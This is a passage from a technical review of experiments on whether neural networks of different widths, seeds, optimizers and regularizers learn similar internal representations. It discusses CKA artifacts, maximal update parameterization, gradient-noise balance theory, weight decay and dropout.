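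Canonical correlation can rise just because there are more units, so the researchers compared 128 randomly chosen units from every network. That is the whole layer in the narrowest networks and less than 4% of the layer in the widest. Sampling so few units should make wide networks look less alike than they are, so it can't explain the result.

However, performance might explain this result. Across pairs of networks, the correlation between test accuracy and the distance between representations was −0.96, so the sweep can't separate an effect of width from an effect of performance.

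Morcos and colleagues expected wider networks to have more similar representations for two reasons. The first was the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that training succeeds when a network contains a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights. Two large networks are more likely to contain the same lucky subnetwork than two small ones. The second was a theorem that infinitely wide networks of the same architecture represent inputs similarly. The theorem holds even for untrained networks, so some of the similarity may not have come from learning.

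A year later, Kornblith and colleagues saw the same trend with CKA, but CKA scores also rise with width for unrelated networks. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) reported a complication in experiments on three image datasets. When a network was very wide or deep relative to the size of its dataset, a single direction dominated the activity of many successive layers. This "block structure" was different in every network, although the networks had other features in common.

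A high-variance direction that only one network has can lower CKA a great deal. Suppose two networks share two directions with variance 1, and each also has a direction of its own with variance $v$. Their CKA is $2/(2+v^2)$, which is 0.67 for $v=1$ and 0.18 for $v=3$, even though the shared features are the same in both cases. A very wide network trained on little data could therefore appear to diverge from other networks even if it still contains all the features they share.

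Later experiments improved on these sweeps by scaling the weights and step sizes so that width no longer changed how far the features moved during training. They also used fresh data throughout, so that the dataset did not become small relative to the network.

### Why widening a network changes its training

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N^{c}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, \phi(w_i \cdot x)$$

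Here $w_i$ are the incoming weights of unit $i$, $a_i$ is its outgoing weight, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function such as a ReLU. The initial weights have the same typical size at every width. The exponent $c$ sets how strongly the network scales down its output as it gets wider.

In one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each unit's incoming weights move by about $\eta N^{-c}$. That changes the unit's contribution to the output by about $\eta N^{-2c}$, and there are $N$ units, so the output changes by about $\eta N^{1-2c}$. To learn at the same speed at every width, the network needs a step size proportional to $N^{2c-1}$. Each unit's weights then move by about $N^{c-1}$:

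| Scaling | $c$ | Step size needed | Movement per unit, width 100 | Movement per unit, width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent | 1/2 | The same at every width | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Maximal update | 1 | Proportional to width | 1 | 1 |

With $c=1/2$, a very wide network fits its data through tiny changes to many units, and its representation stays close to its random starting point. Standard parameterization, the usual way of setting up networks, has the same large-width limit. A width sweep could then show alignment rising towards 1 even though the networks had learned hardly any features.

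The distortion can also go the other way with Adam, a widely used optimizer that moves every weight by roughly the step size, however large or small its gradient. A unit with $N$ inputs adds up $N$ such changes, so its activation can move by up to $N$ times the step size. Morcos and colleagues used Adam with the same step size at every width, so their wider networks may have changed their features more at each step. Their networks also rescaled each unit's activity during training, which makes the size of the effect hard to predict.

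They also trained 200 networks of identical architecture with different step sizes. The representations fell into five clusters that matched the step sizes, even though all the networks reached similar training loss. If widening a network acts like changing its step size, it could move the network from one cluster to another. The experimenter would then attribute the change in alignment to capacity when it came from the optimizer's inductive bias.

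Maximal update parameterization, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021, is designed to avoid this. It sets each layer's starting weights and step size so that the features in every layer move by about the same amount at any width. For the network above, this means $c=1$. The best step size also stays nearly the same as the network widens, so a researcher can tune a narrow network and reuse its settings. Otherwise, a single step size might suit some widths better than others, and a difference in tuning would look like an effect of width.

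### Agreement across widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, used maximal update parameterization to train image classifiers and language models at many widths. Beyond a certain width, making a network wider hardly changed its loss at any point in training. The width this took depended on the task:

| Training data | Width at which loss curves nearly coincide |
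|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images, one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet photographs, four passes | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, encyclopedia text, one pass | About 4,000 |

Sufficiently wide networks also agreed on individual test images and words, giving the correct answer nearly the same score. The CKA between each network's representation and that of the widest network rose towards 1 with width. Inflated CKA could explain some of that rise, but not the agreement on individual predictions. The networks had also moved away from their initial state. In the CIFAR-5m networks, training clearly changed the distribution of the units' inputs, and the change was almost the same at every width. Vyas and colleagues found no such consistency under neural tangent scaling.

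The capacity hypothesis predicts this plateau. As expected, harder tasks needed more width to reach it, but the three rows of the table also differ in architecture and type of data, so the order of the widths only suggests that difficulty was the cause.

There is another possible reason for agreement to grow with width. According to the theory behind maximal update parameterization, each unit in a very wide layer is an independent draw from a distribution that doesn't depend on the seed. A trained network's kernel then gets more precise as $N$ grows, just as an untrained network's does. If the squared sampling error is $r/N$ times the squared size of the true kernel, two networks with different seeds have a CKA of

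$$\frac{1}{1 + r/N}$$

For $r=100$, this is 0.5 at width 100 and 0.91 at width 1,000. Alignment rises even though all the networks sample from the same set of features.

Vyas and colleagues found that such noise explains only part of the difference between narrow and wide networks. They averaged the outputs of many narrow networks with different seeds, which cancels the differences between seeds. This average should have performed as well as a wide network if noise were the only difference, but a single wide network did better than an ensemble of narrower ones. At narrow widths, this systematic gap was much larger than the effect of the seed.

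So narrow networks can differ from wide networks in the same way and still closely resemble one another. A width sweep should therefore report both the alignment between seeds at each width and the alignment of networks at each width with the widest networks.

The researchers traced part of the systematic gap to learning speed. When a network's features barely change during training, its kernel determines how quickly it learns each part of a task. In narrower networks, a larger share of the task was learned slowly. Analyzing the trained CIFAR-5m networks gave a similar result. This suggests that some of width's advantage comes from faster learning, and that narrow networks might close some of the gap with longer training.

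For the harder tasks, though, narrow networks fell further behind as training went on, and the width needed for agreement kept growing. Vyas and colleagues caution that their result holds only for a fixed length of training. Developers usually train larger models for longer, so agreement at a fixed training length doesn't show that a series of real models will approach the same limit.

Repeating the data also weakened the agreement. On a fixed set of 200,000 images, performance on the training images differed between widths even for the widest networks, although performance on new images still converged. When half the labels in a set of 50,000 images were wrong, performance on new images also differed clearly between widths. This fits the earlier finding that private structure appears when networks are large relative to their data. A width sweep on a small, repeated dataset therefore tests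 memorization as well as capacity.

### The critical width

The cleanest test of capacity is to calculate how much width a set of tasks needs and then check whether networks learn the tasks at that width. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, did this with linear networks that had a shared layer of $N$ units and a separate output layer for each of 32 tasks. Each task depended on a single direction in a 1,024-dimensional input, and the 32 directions were perpendicular, so each task needed its own dimension. Task $k$ appeared with a frequency proportional to $1/k^2$, so the most common task made up about 62% of the training examples and the rarest about 0.06%.

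A network with $N$ units gets the lowest average error by learning the $N$ most common tasks and ignoring the rest. Only networks of width $k$ or more should therefore learn the $k$th most common task. The researchers trained networks of 17 widths from 1 to 64 and measured how much of each task's direction the shared layer retained. The results matched this prediction, apart from small deviations where the tested widths were too far apart to show the width at which each task was first learned.

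They measured what each network learned, not whether two networks align, but we can calculate what the staircase implies for alignment. Suppose two networks of the same width learn the 32 tasks with the same frequencies and represent every direction they keep with equal variance. Both keep the same $N$ directions, so their CKA is 1 at every width up to 32, and extra width lets them learn more without making them more alike.

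The outcome is different if the second network sees the tasks with the frequencies reversed, so that task 32 is its most common. At width $N$, the first network keeps tasks 1 to $N$ and the second keeps the last $N$. For isotropic test inputs, this gives:

| Width | Tasks that both networks keep | CKA if unused dimensions shrink to zero | CKA if unused dimensions stay at full size |
|---|---|---|---|
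| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| 48 | 32 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 32 | 1 | 0.52 |

Past width 32, each network has more dimensions than tasks. The extra dimensions start out pointing in random directions, and the loss doesn't penalize them. Weight decay would shrink them and let alignment level off at 1, but without it alignment would fall as the networks widened. So whether alignment plateaus depends on inductive bias, even in a case built to isolate capacity.

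In a version where each task needed several directions, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues extended training from 100,000 steps to a million, but the networks still did not learn the tasks that had not fitted. These networks could have learned any one of the rare tasks if trained on it alone. They failed to learn them in the mixture because the common tasks reduced the error more and took up the available width.

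Width also affected how well networks learned from examples spaced far apart. The researchers withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, which kept its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep improving. Since only the timing of the data changed, this effect concerns optimization.

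They found a similar pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters and widths from 64 to 4,096. They mixed ordinary text with a made-up task that required judging which of two words came first in a secret ordering of 100 words. Larger models could learn the task when it appeared less often. When the task was fairly common, models of different sizes with the same general language loss also had about the same loss on the task. When it was rare, the smaller models stopped improving on it one after another while the larger ones continued. However, all the models started with the same step size, which may have suited some widths better than others because maximal update scaling wasn't used.

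These results suggest that if larger models align more because they have learned rarer features, widening them should raise alignment mainly on rare inputs. Bangachev and colleagues found lower alignment on rare words than on common ones. Repeating their comparison on models that differ only in width would show whether the gap closes as width increases.

### Differences between runs in an artificial language

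Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, compared networks that differed only in their random seed. They trained small networks on artificial languages in which the next word depended on a word form (one of 60), a grammatical class (one of four), the particular combination of form and class, and a context. They averaged each network's representations over contexts, then divided the variation into shares for form, class and combination.

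At width 8, two runs on the same language typically differed by 0.70 in the share for form and by 0.73 in the share for class. At width 32, the differences were 0.16 and 0.15. The shares add up to 1, so a difference of 0.70 could mean that form accounts for 85% of the variation and class for 15% in one run, and the reverse in the other.

A simple case shows how a difference in variance shares relates to an alignment score. Suppose form and class take up one dimension each, and the networks differ only in how much variance each dimension gets. If the shares are 0.85 and 0.15 in one network and the reverse in the other, CKA is 0.34. It rises to 0.95 if the shares are 0.58 and 0.42 in one and the reverse in the other. If the real representations were anything like this, alignment would rise substantially from width 8 to width 32.

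Houghton and colleagues attribute the variation at low width to the different ways a network can distribute information when its capacity is limited. This explanation is a version of the capacity hypothesis, in which small networks miss the best solution in different ways. But the wider networks also predicted the language much better. The median Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones, fell from 0.6473 at width 8 to 0.0016 at width 256. Nearly all the runs had stopped improving, so more training would probably not have helped the narrow networks much. A different step size might have helped them, because every width used the same one.

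The experiment contains a sharper test of capacity that needs no new training. The researchers varied the number of independent directions in the effect of the form–class combinations, and this determines how many dimensions a language needs:

| Directions for combinations | Total directions needed | Narrowest tested width that is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 64 | 76 | 128 |
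| 177 | 189 | 256 |

If runs agree more because they have enough room, the differences between them should shrink at a different width in each row. If width helps optimization in general, the differences should shrink at about the same width in every row. The published figures of 0.70 and 0.16 pool all the languages, so they can't distinguish these possibilities. Nonlinear units may shift the widths, but the order of the rows should stay the same.

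### Seeds and sizes of a language model

The Pythia language models are useful for testing the effect of size because models of every size are trained on the same text in the same order. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined models trained from nine random seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he recorded how strongly their attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words a model draws on, attended to the immediately preceding word.

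In every model, this behaviour appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps. The curves showing its growth had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The correlations were higher for larger models. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, they appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

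The correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that jump once from low to high at about the same time will be strongly correlated. With 16 points, two such curves that jump one point apart near the middle have a correlation of 0.88. The result therefore mainly shows that the models develop this behaviour at a similar time. It concerns one simple attention pattern rather than representations in general, and the larger models differ in depth as well as width. These 36 networks would still be very useful for a direct test, because they provide 36 pairs of seeds at each size, and computing calibrated CKA and neighbour scores for them would require no further training.

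Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, compared Pythia models with people. For each of many concepts, such as "cat", they found the units whose activity distinguished sentences about the concept from other sentences. They treated two concepts as similar if they had many of these units in common, and correlated this similarity with human ratings:

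| Parameters | Correlation with human ratings | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| 1 billion | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 12 billion | 0.79 | 0.32 |

The correlation between human raters was 0.84, so there was little room for the largest model to improve. Even so, similarity rose mostly across model sizes where accuracy barely changed, and it had nearly levelled off by the sizes where accuracy rose most. This is some evidence against the idea that competence alone drives alignment, at least on this measure. The plateau depends on the threshold for selecting units. With a stricter threshold, the larger models pulled ahead, because the smaller ones had so few qualifying units that many pairs of concepts had none in common. Like the earlier comparison with people by Studdiford and colleagues, this is only indirect evidence about convergence between models.

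### When only the smallest network found the rule

Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to have a stronger simplicity bias. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, reached the opposite conclusion from a small experiment. They trained transformers to add and subtract single digits but withheld every sum and difference of 5 and 7, which left 196 expressions for training. They then gave each network ten attempts at each of the four missing expressions:

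| Width | Layers | Parameters | Correct answers on withheld expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1,460 | 40 of 40 |
| 28 | 1 | 5,260 | 0 of 40 |
| 56 | 1 | 19,940 | 0 of 40 |
| 384 | 6 | 10.63 million | 0 of 40 |

All four networks answered the training expressions correctly. Barron and White argue that the smallest network lacked the capacity to memorize them and had to find a more compact solution, and that this bias toward compact solutions weakens as capacity grows. Giving every network the same regularization did not change the pattern. The largest network still failed after 1.5 million steps.

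The evidence is weak. The forty attempts covered only four expressions, so they amount to four test cases, and the paper reports no repeat runs with other seeds. The smallest network had learned only a narrow rule, since it got none of the additions right when the inputs went up to 19. The smallest network's score of 40 was its best during training, although it reached perfect accuracy several times. The largest network differed in depth and step size as well as width, so only the three smaller ones form a proper width sweep.

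Still, the result suggests that alignment could fall with width. If small networks all have to learn the same rule while larger ones memorize in different ways, the small ones should be more alike. Morcos and colleagues found something similar when they varied the labels instead of the width. Networks that had to memorize random labels were less alike in their later layers than networks trained on true labels, though both groups reached near-zero training loss. But wider networks were more alike in their width sweep, which also made 100 passes through the same images. So repeated data may allow networks to diverge, but they don't always do so. Training several seeds at widths 14, 28 and 56 and comparing their representations would show whether alignment falls with width in the arithmetic case.

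### Telling the explanations apart

A rise in alignment with width can mean that the networks can now hold the features they need, that they optimize better, or that their inductive bias has changed. Averaging over more units can also produce it. Each explanation predicts a different response to some further change:

| Explanation | What to do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The networks can now hold the needed features | Change how many features the tasks require | The rise ends at a different width, which the number of features predicts |
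| Wider networks optimize better | Train narrow networks for longer, or retune their step size | The narrow networks catch up |
| The inductive bias has changed | Keep the width fixed and change only the scale of the output, which changes how far features move | Alignment changes in the same way without any widening |
| There are more units to average over | Pool the units of several narrow networks | Two pools align as well as two wide networks with the same total number of units |

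Pruning is another way to separate capacity from optimization. Morcos and colleagues note that removing units or weights from a large trained network has often given a better small network than training a small one from scratch. An experimenter could prune wide networks down to a width at which networks trained from scratch align poorly. If the pruned networks align well with one another, that width was enough to hold the shared features, and training from scratch had failed to find them.

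A plateau supports the capacity explanation only if it begins at the predicted width, because alignment also levels off when the score reaches its maximum. The score can stay below its maximum if the two networks weight the same features differently, as in the earlier linear example, where CKA levelled off at 0.8. A further rise past the critical width then points to a simplicity bias that strengthens with size, provided that the loss is equal at those widths, the rise persists under maximal update parameterization, and averaging over more units doesn't explain it.

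The 32-task network would suit this experiment because its critical width is known. One could train pairs of networks with reversed task frequencies at widths from 8 to 128, using fresh data and ten seeds, and repeat the sweep with and without weight decay. The capacity hypothesis predicts that alignment will begin to rise above width 16 and stop rising at 32 in both sweeps. Past 32, any difference between the sweeps would come from weight decay, since the networks could already hold every task.

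## Experiments that change the optimizer or regularization

An experiment on inductive bias keeps the tasks, data and network size fixed and changes how training selects among solutions that fit equally well. The experimenter can change the step size, the batch size or the whole optimizer, or add an explicit regularizer such as weight decay. The strongest theoretical result about such changes, by Ziyin and Chuang, complicates the simplicity bias hypothesis. Huh and colleagues list weight decay among the possible sources of a simplicity bias that makes networks converge, but in Ziyin and Chuang's model weight decay destroys perfect alignment.

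### How finite steps select a representation

The theorem concerns a stack of $D$ trainable linear layers inside a larger network:

$$f(x) = M_{\text{out}}\, W_D \cdots W_1\, M_{\text{in}}\, x$$

Training changes only the $W$ matrices. The two $M$ matrices are fixed and invertible, and represent the rest of the network. Two such networks, A and B, may differ in width, depth, starting weights and $M$ matrices. Both learn the same noisy labels, $y = Vx + \epsilon$, but B may receive $Zx$ as input instead of $x$, where $Z$ is any invertible matrix. The inputs $x$ and $Zx$ crudely model a photograph and a caption of the same scene.

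As in the two-layer case, almost none of the weight settings that minimize the loss align the two networks' representations. The proof identifies which of these settings stochastic gradient descent tends to reach.

Each update moves the weights in a straight line along the slope at the starting point, although the slope changes along the way. To first order in the step size $\eta$, and leaving out a constant factor, this has the same effect as following the slope exactly on a loss with an extra term:

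$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\, \mathbb{E}\|\nabla \ell\|^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. At the lowest loss, the gradients average to zero across examples, but individual gradients are not zero because noisy labels pull the weights in different directions. The extra term favours solutions where the individual gradients are small.

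Stretching a layer makes its own gradients smaller and those of the next layer larger. Suppose the squared gradients of two neighbouring layers average 16 and 1. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's leaves every output the same, but changes the two figures to 4 and 4, so the total falls from 17 to 8. Any further stretch in the same direction would raise it again. Applying this argument to every possible stretch gives a balance condition:

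$$\mathbb{E}[hh^\top] \propto \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

where $h$ is the representation at a layer and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. The representation has to vary most in the directions to which the loss is most sensitive.

Together with the requirement that the network fits $V$, this leaves one solution, apart from a rotation $R$ and an overall scale $c$:

$$h = c\,R\,\sqrt{S}\,E\,\Sigma_x^{-1/2}\,x$$

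$\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_\epsilon$ are the covariances of the inputs and the label noise, and $S$ and $E$ are the singular values and right singular vectors of $\Sigma_\epsilon^{1/2} V \Sigma_x^{1/2}$. The formula does not contain $Z$, the $M$ matrices, the width, the depth or the position of the layer, so every hidden layer of A matches every hidden layer of B, and their CKA is 1.

The result assumes that each layer is at least as wide as the rank of $V$, that there is no weight decay, and that the label noise affects every output direction and is independent of the input. It also assumes that training reaches the minimum of the loss with the extra term. The proof identifies that minimum but does not show that training reaches it.

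This last assumption matters a great deal for large networks. If a network fits every training example exactly, the gradient on every example is zero and the extra term can't distinguish between such solutions. The same happens if each batch contains the whole training set, because the batch's gradient is zero at the lowest loss.

### The different balance under weight decay

For a two-layer network it is easy to write out both penalties. If $\Sigma_x$ is now the covariance of the inputs as the network receives them, the gradient term is proportional to

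$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_x)\,\mathrm{tr}(W_2^\top \Sigma_\epsilon W_2) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\epsilon)\,\mathrm{tr}(W_1 \Sigma_x W_1^\top)$$

while weight decay penalizes

$$\mathrm{tr}(W_2^\top W_2) + \mathrm{tr}(W_1 W_1^\top)$$

The gradient term depends on how much activity the first layer produces, while weight decay depends only on the size of its weights. The distinction matters when the inputs come in different units. (If the label noise is equal in all outputs, the gradient term also measures how sensitive the network is to noise in its weights, which was the requirement that fixed the geometry in the analysis by Braun and colleagues.)

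Suppose $x$ has two uncorrelated entries with variance 1, and the labels are $x$ plus equal noise in both entries. Network A receives $x$, and network B receives $(x_1, 10x_2)$. For B to output $x_2$, its two weights for that entry, one in each layer, must multiply to $1/10$. Weight decay makes these weights equal, at $1/\sqrt{10}$ each, so B represents the second entry as $\sqrt{10}\,x_2$. Its CKA with A is then $11/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{101})$, or 0.77. Under the gradient term, B's incoming weight instead shrinks until both entries of its representation have the same variance, and CKA is 1.

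The same calculation works for other differences between the networks:

| Difference between A and B | CKA under the gradient term | CKA under weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seed | 1 | 1 |
| B receives the second input multiplied by 10 | 1 | 0.77 |
| B's second label is multiplied by 10 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Weight decay gives two networks the same geometry if they differ only in their seed, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that weight decay made linear autoencoders align. It doesn't give them the same geometry when they receive different views of the data, as a vision model and a language model do.

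In deeper networks, weight decay should lower CKA between corresponding layers most near the input. In a ten-layer version of the example in the second row, CKA would be 0.72 at the first hidden layer and 0.98 at the last. An experimenter could look for this pattern in already trained networks.

The third row is relevant to task breadth. Multiplying a label by ten changes how much each output counts, as changing the task might, and it breaks alignment even under the gradient term. Ziyin and Chuang derived this effect but noted that no experiment had yet confirmed it. Their theorem therefore explains why networks trained on the same task converge, but it gives no reason to expect networks trained on different tasks to do so.

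They describe six ways in which perfect alignment can break:

| Change to the setting | Why alignment breaks |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | It balances the sizes of the weights instead of the gradients |
| Infinitely small steps | The gradient term vanishes, and some differences between the starting weights of neighbouring layers last through training |
| Transformed labels | The preferred representation depends on the labels and their noise |
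| Training that ends at a saddle point | The network has learned only some of the directions in $V$ |
| Inputs with features that only one network receives | The networks represent different information if the labels depend on those features |
| The edge of stability | The aligned solution lies where the loss curves too sharply for the step size, so training can't settle there |

The second and last rows suggest that alignment may be highest at an intermediate step size. If so, an experiment with only two step sizes could show alignment rising, falling or staying the same, depending on which two it used.

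### Experiments with batch size and weight decay

*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025), a companion paper presented at NeurIPS, tested the theory on linear and nonlinear networks. One experiment trained pairs of six-layer networks on handwritten digits. The second network in each pair received the images multiplied by a random matrix, which scrambled the pixels. The two networks became almost perfectly aligned at every pair of layers, and much more aligned with each other than with the images. This happened both with linear networks and with networks that used tanh, a smooth nonlinearity.

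The theorem doesn't cover tanh networks or Adam, the optimizer used to train them. Adam in effect gives each weight its own step size, whereas the theorem assumes a single step size for all weights. The tanh result suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the exact conditions of the proof, but it leaves open whether the gradient term caused the effect.

Another experiment varied the inductive bias directly. The researchers generated labels with a fixed random network, then trained pairs of two-layer networks with 100 hidden units to reproduce them, again transforming the inputs for the second network. They repeated this for linear and ReLU networks, with stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, at several batch sizes and strengths of weight decay. Alignment did not depend on batch size, but it disappeared when weight decay was large. During training, alignment rose as the gradient term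 fell, and it tracked that fall more closely than the fall in the loss, which is some evidence that something other than competence aligned the networks.

The weight decay result is harder to interpret. The companion paper proves that without the gradient term, even a vanishingly small weight decay selects a different solution, but in the experiment only a large weight decay removed alignment. Large weight decay also pulls a network's outputs towards zero, so the networks may have stopped aligning partly because they no longer fitted the data.

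The theory offers a sharper test. Averaging $B$ examples into a batch divides the squared gradient noise by $B$, so the strength of the gradient term relative to weight decay $\gamma$ is proportional to

$$\frac{\eta}{B\,\gamma}$$

Without weight decay, nothing competes with the gradient term, and changing the batch size makes no difference to the final solution. With weight decay, doubling the batch size should halve the weight decay needed to break alignment. A poor fit would not produce this pattern, because how far weight decay pulls the outputs towards zero doesn't depend on the batch size in the same way.

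Ziyin and colleagues also found positive CKA between the layers of image transformers of different sizes that other groups had trained on ImageNet. This adds little evidence because they computed CKA on only 300 images at a time. With that many images, two layers of unrelated noise would have a CKA of about 0.72 if each had 768 units, the width of the smallest of these models. Developers also usually train such models with weight decay, which, according to the theory, works against alignment between different views.

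Both papers argue that none of the three proposed causes is at work in their model, because there is only one task, every network has enough capacity, and all the solutions compute the same function and so count as equally simple. The last point depends on whether simplicity describes the function or the network's internal representation. Huh and colleagues are concerned with the representation, since they ask what would stop a large network from learning "an overly complicated and distinct representation". A preference for small gradients answers that question, because it is an inductive bias that selects one representation among many. It fits the third hypothesis if "simple" can mean having small gradients, but not if it means the function has a short description.

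### Dropout and the random seed

Researchers measured the effect of regularization on alignment before the platonic hypothesis was proposed. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) asked whether neuroscientists could safely compare a brain with a single trained network. They trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their starting weights. All ten reached between 84.4% and 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

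To compare two copies, they listed the distances between all pairs of 1,000 test images in each network and squared the correlation between the two lists. This score averaged only 0.44 in the last layer. Using Euclidean distance instead of correlation distance raised it to 0.74, a change as large as the effects of many experimental treatments. The positions of the ten categories relative to one another were mostly similar across networks, with a score of 0.88 for the category averages, but the arrangement of images within each category differed.

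Mehrer and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. They trained ten networks at each of nine dropout levels:

| Probability of switching off a unit | Similarity of image distances | Similarity of category averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.647, the highest | – |
| 0.8 | Lower than at 0.6 | 0.74 |

This is good evidence that an explicit regularizer can make networks more alike, and that too much of it reverses the effect. However, dropout also packed the images of each category more tightly together, so distances between categories, which were already similar across networks, made up more of the total variation. This could raise the score even if distances between images within each category still differed across networks. Computing the score separately for pairs of images within a category, at every dropout level,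 would show whether those distances also became more similar.

Dropout lowered accuracy on the training images, but moderate levels of it raised accuracy on new images. Better performance alone can't explain the rise in similarity, because during training similarity was highest after the first pass through the data and fell as accuracy improved, with a correlation of −0.91. Barely trained networks may resemble one another because they still reflect the raw pixels, so the correlation doesn't show that better performance makes networks less similar.

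### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same outputs but were found by very different searches. Each network draws one picture by mapping a pixel's position to its colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every possible input. Each hidden unit's activity also forms a picture, which makes the whole representation visible.

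Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations with no preset target. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced variations on the networks that generated them. One lineage led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed, then used gradient descent to train the same architecture from random weights to draw the same skull.

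The two networks produce skulls that look the same but compute them differently. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and the whole skull is built from only 24 distinct activation patterns. In the trained network, the hidden layers contain irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing single weights in the evolved network can open the mouth or close one eye, while similar changes in the trained network distort the picture.

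The difference remained when the researchers viewed the activity along its principal directions, when they changed the weights in random directions, and when they trained networks made only of ReLUs, so it isn't just a matter of coordinates. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple.

The experiment can't show which part of the search was responsible for the difference, because the searches differed in several ways:

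- Picbreeder had no target, while gradient descent had one from the start.
- NEAT began with small networks and added units, while gradient descent used a fixed architecture.
- People chose the parents, and people like symmetrical pictures. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors well before anything that looked like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that Picbreeder's lack of an explicit target matters more than its evolutionary algorithm. They cite earlier work by Woolley and Stanley, who used NEAT to evolve networks towards Picbreeder images as explicit targets and got much more bloated networks than the originals. Drawing one picture is also an easy task, which by the contravariance principle has many solutions. Kumar and colleagues propose training one network on two, four or eight skulls to see whether it learns the symmetry, which would test task breadth on the same material.

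*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) came closer to isolating inductive bias by testing a narrower change. It kept gradient descent and added a regularizer that favors regular activation patterns. The resulting patterns looked more like those of the evolved networks, which suggests that the right regularizer can replace at least part of the evolutionary history. The difference may also have practical effects, since *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) used the skull, butterfly and apple networks and linked better-organized representations to less forgetting when a network learns something new.

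### Measuring simplicity separately from alignment

To test whether stronger regularization makes networks more alike by leading them to simpler solutions, the experimenter has to choose a measure of simplicity in advance and compute it for each network alone. If the only evidence of simplicity is that the networks agree, the explanation is circular.

Huh (2024), in *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, uses the effective rank of the kernel, which is roughly the number of directions that a representation uses. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance in direction $i$, one common definition is

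$$r = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one of them has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Low effective rank doesn't guarantee alignment. Two networks that each keep a single direction both have an effective rank of 1, but their CKA is 0 if the directions are perpendicular. For isotropic inputs with 64 dimensions, two networks that each keep 16 random directions have an average CKA of 0.25, and two that each keep 4 average 0.06. So if regularization lowers the rank and alignment rises, the networks must be keeping the same few directions.

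Which solution is simpler can depend on the measure. In the linear network that reproduces two isotropic inputs, stretching the second entry tenfold lowers the effective rank from 2 to 1.06 but greatly increases the squared weights, the measure of complexity that weight decay minimizes. An experimenter who chose a measure after seeing the alignment scores could therefore support either conclusion.

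Adding layers to networks to strengthen their low-rank bias can also make them worse at a task. Huh trained ReLU networks of various depths on linear tasks and found that deeper networks were worse at fitting tasks of high rank, even after he tried many training settings. Shallow networks fitted the same tasks perfectly.

Another possible measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest description of what the network has learned. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, found that networks learn simpler, more structured mappings faster than complex ones. Simplicity therefore depends partly on when training stops. A network trained with a small step size may look simpler after a fixed number of updates only because it hasn't yet learned the complicated part of the task.

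Step size and batch size are awkward treatments because they also change how quickly a network moves towards the aligned solution. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, halving the step size about doubles the number of updates needed to fit the data. Movement among equally good solutions is much slower, because each update moves the weights among them by an amount proportional to $\eta^2/B$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ is the batch size. Moving equally far towards the aligned solution therefore requires four times as many updates if the step size is halved, and twice as many if the batch size is doubled. Two runs with the same loss and number of updates could differ in alignment only because one had moved further.

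Experiments on step size or batch size should train until the representations stop changing and report the loss throughout. Alternatively, researchers can keep the step size and batch size fixed and add the gradient penalty explicitly at several strengths. They can then also reverse the penalty's sign, which they can't do by changing the batch size.

### Comparing networks with different biases

Suppose ten networks trained with the same regularizer learn closely aligned representations. They may have converged on a simple solution that other regularizers would also find, or on a geometry specific to their regularizer. Comparing these networks only with each other can't distinguish these explanations. The experimenter needs a second group trained with a different regularizer, and must compare networks both within and across the groups.

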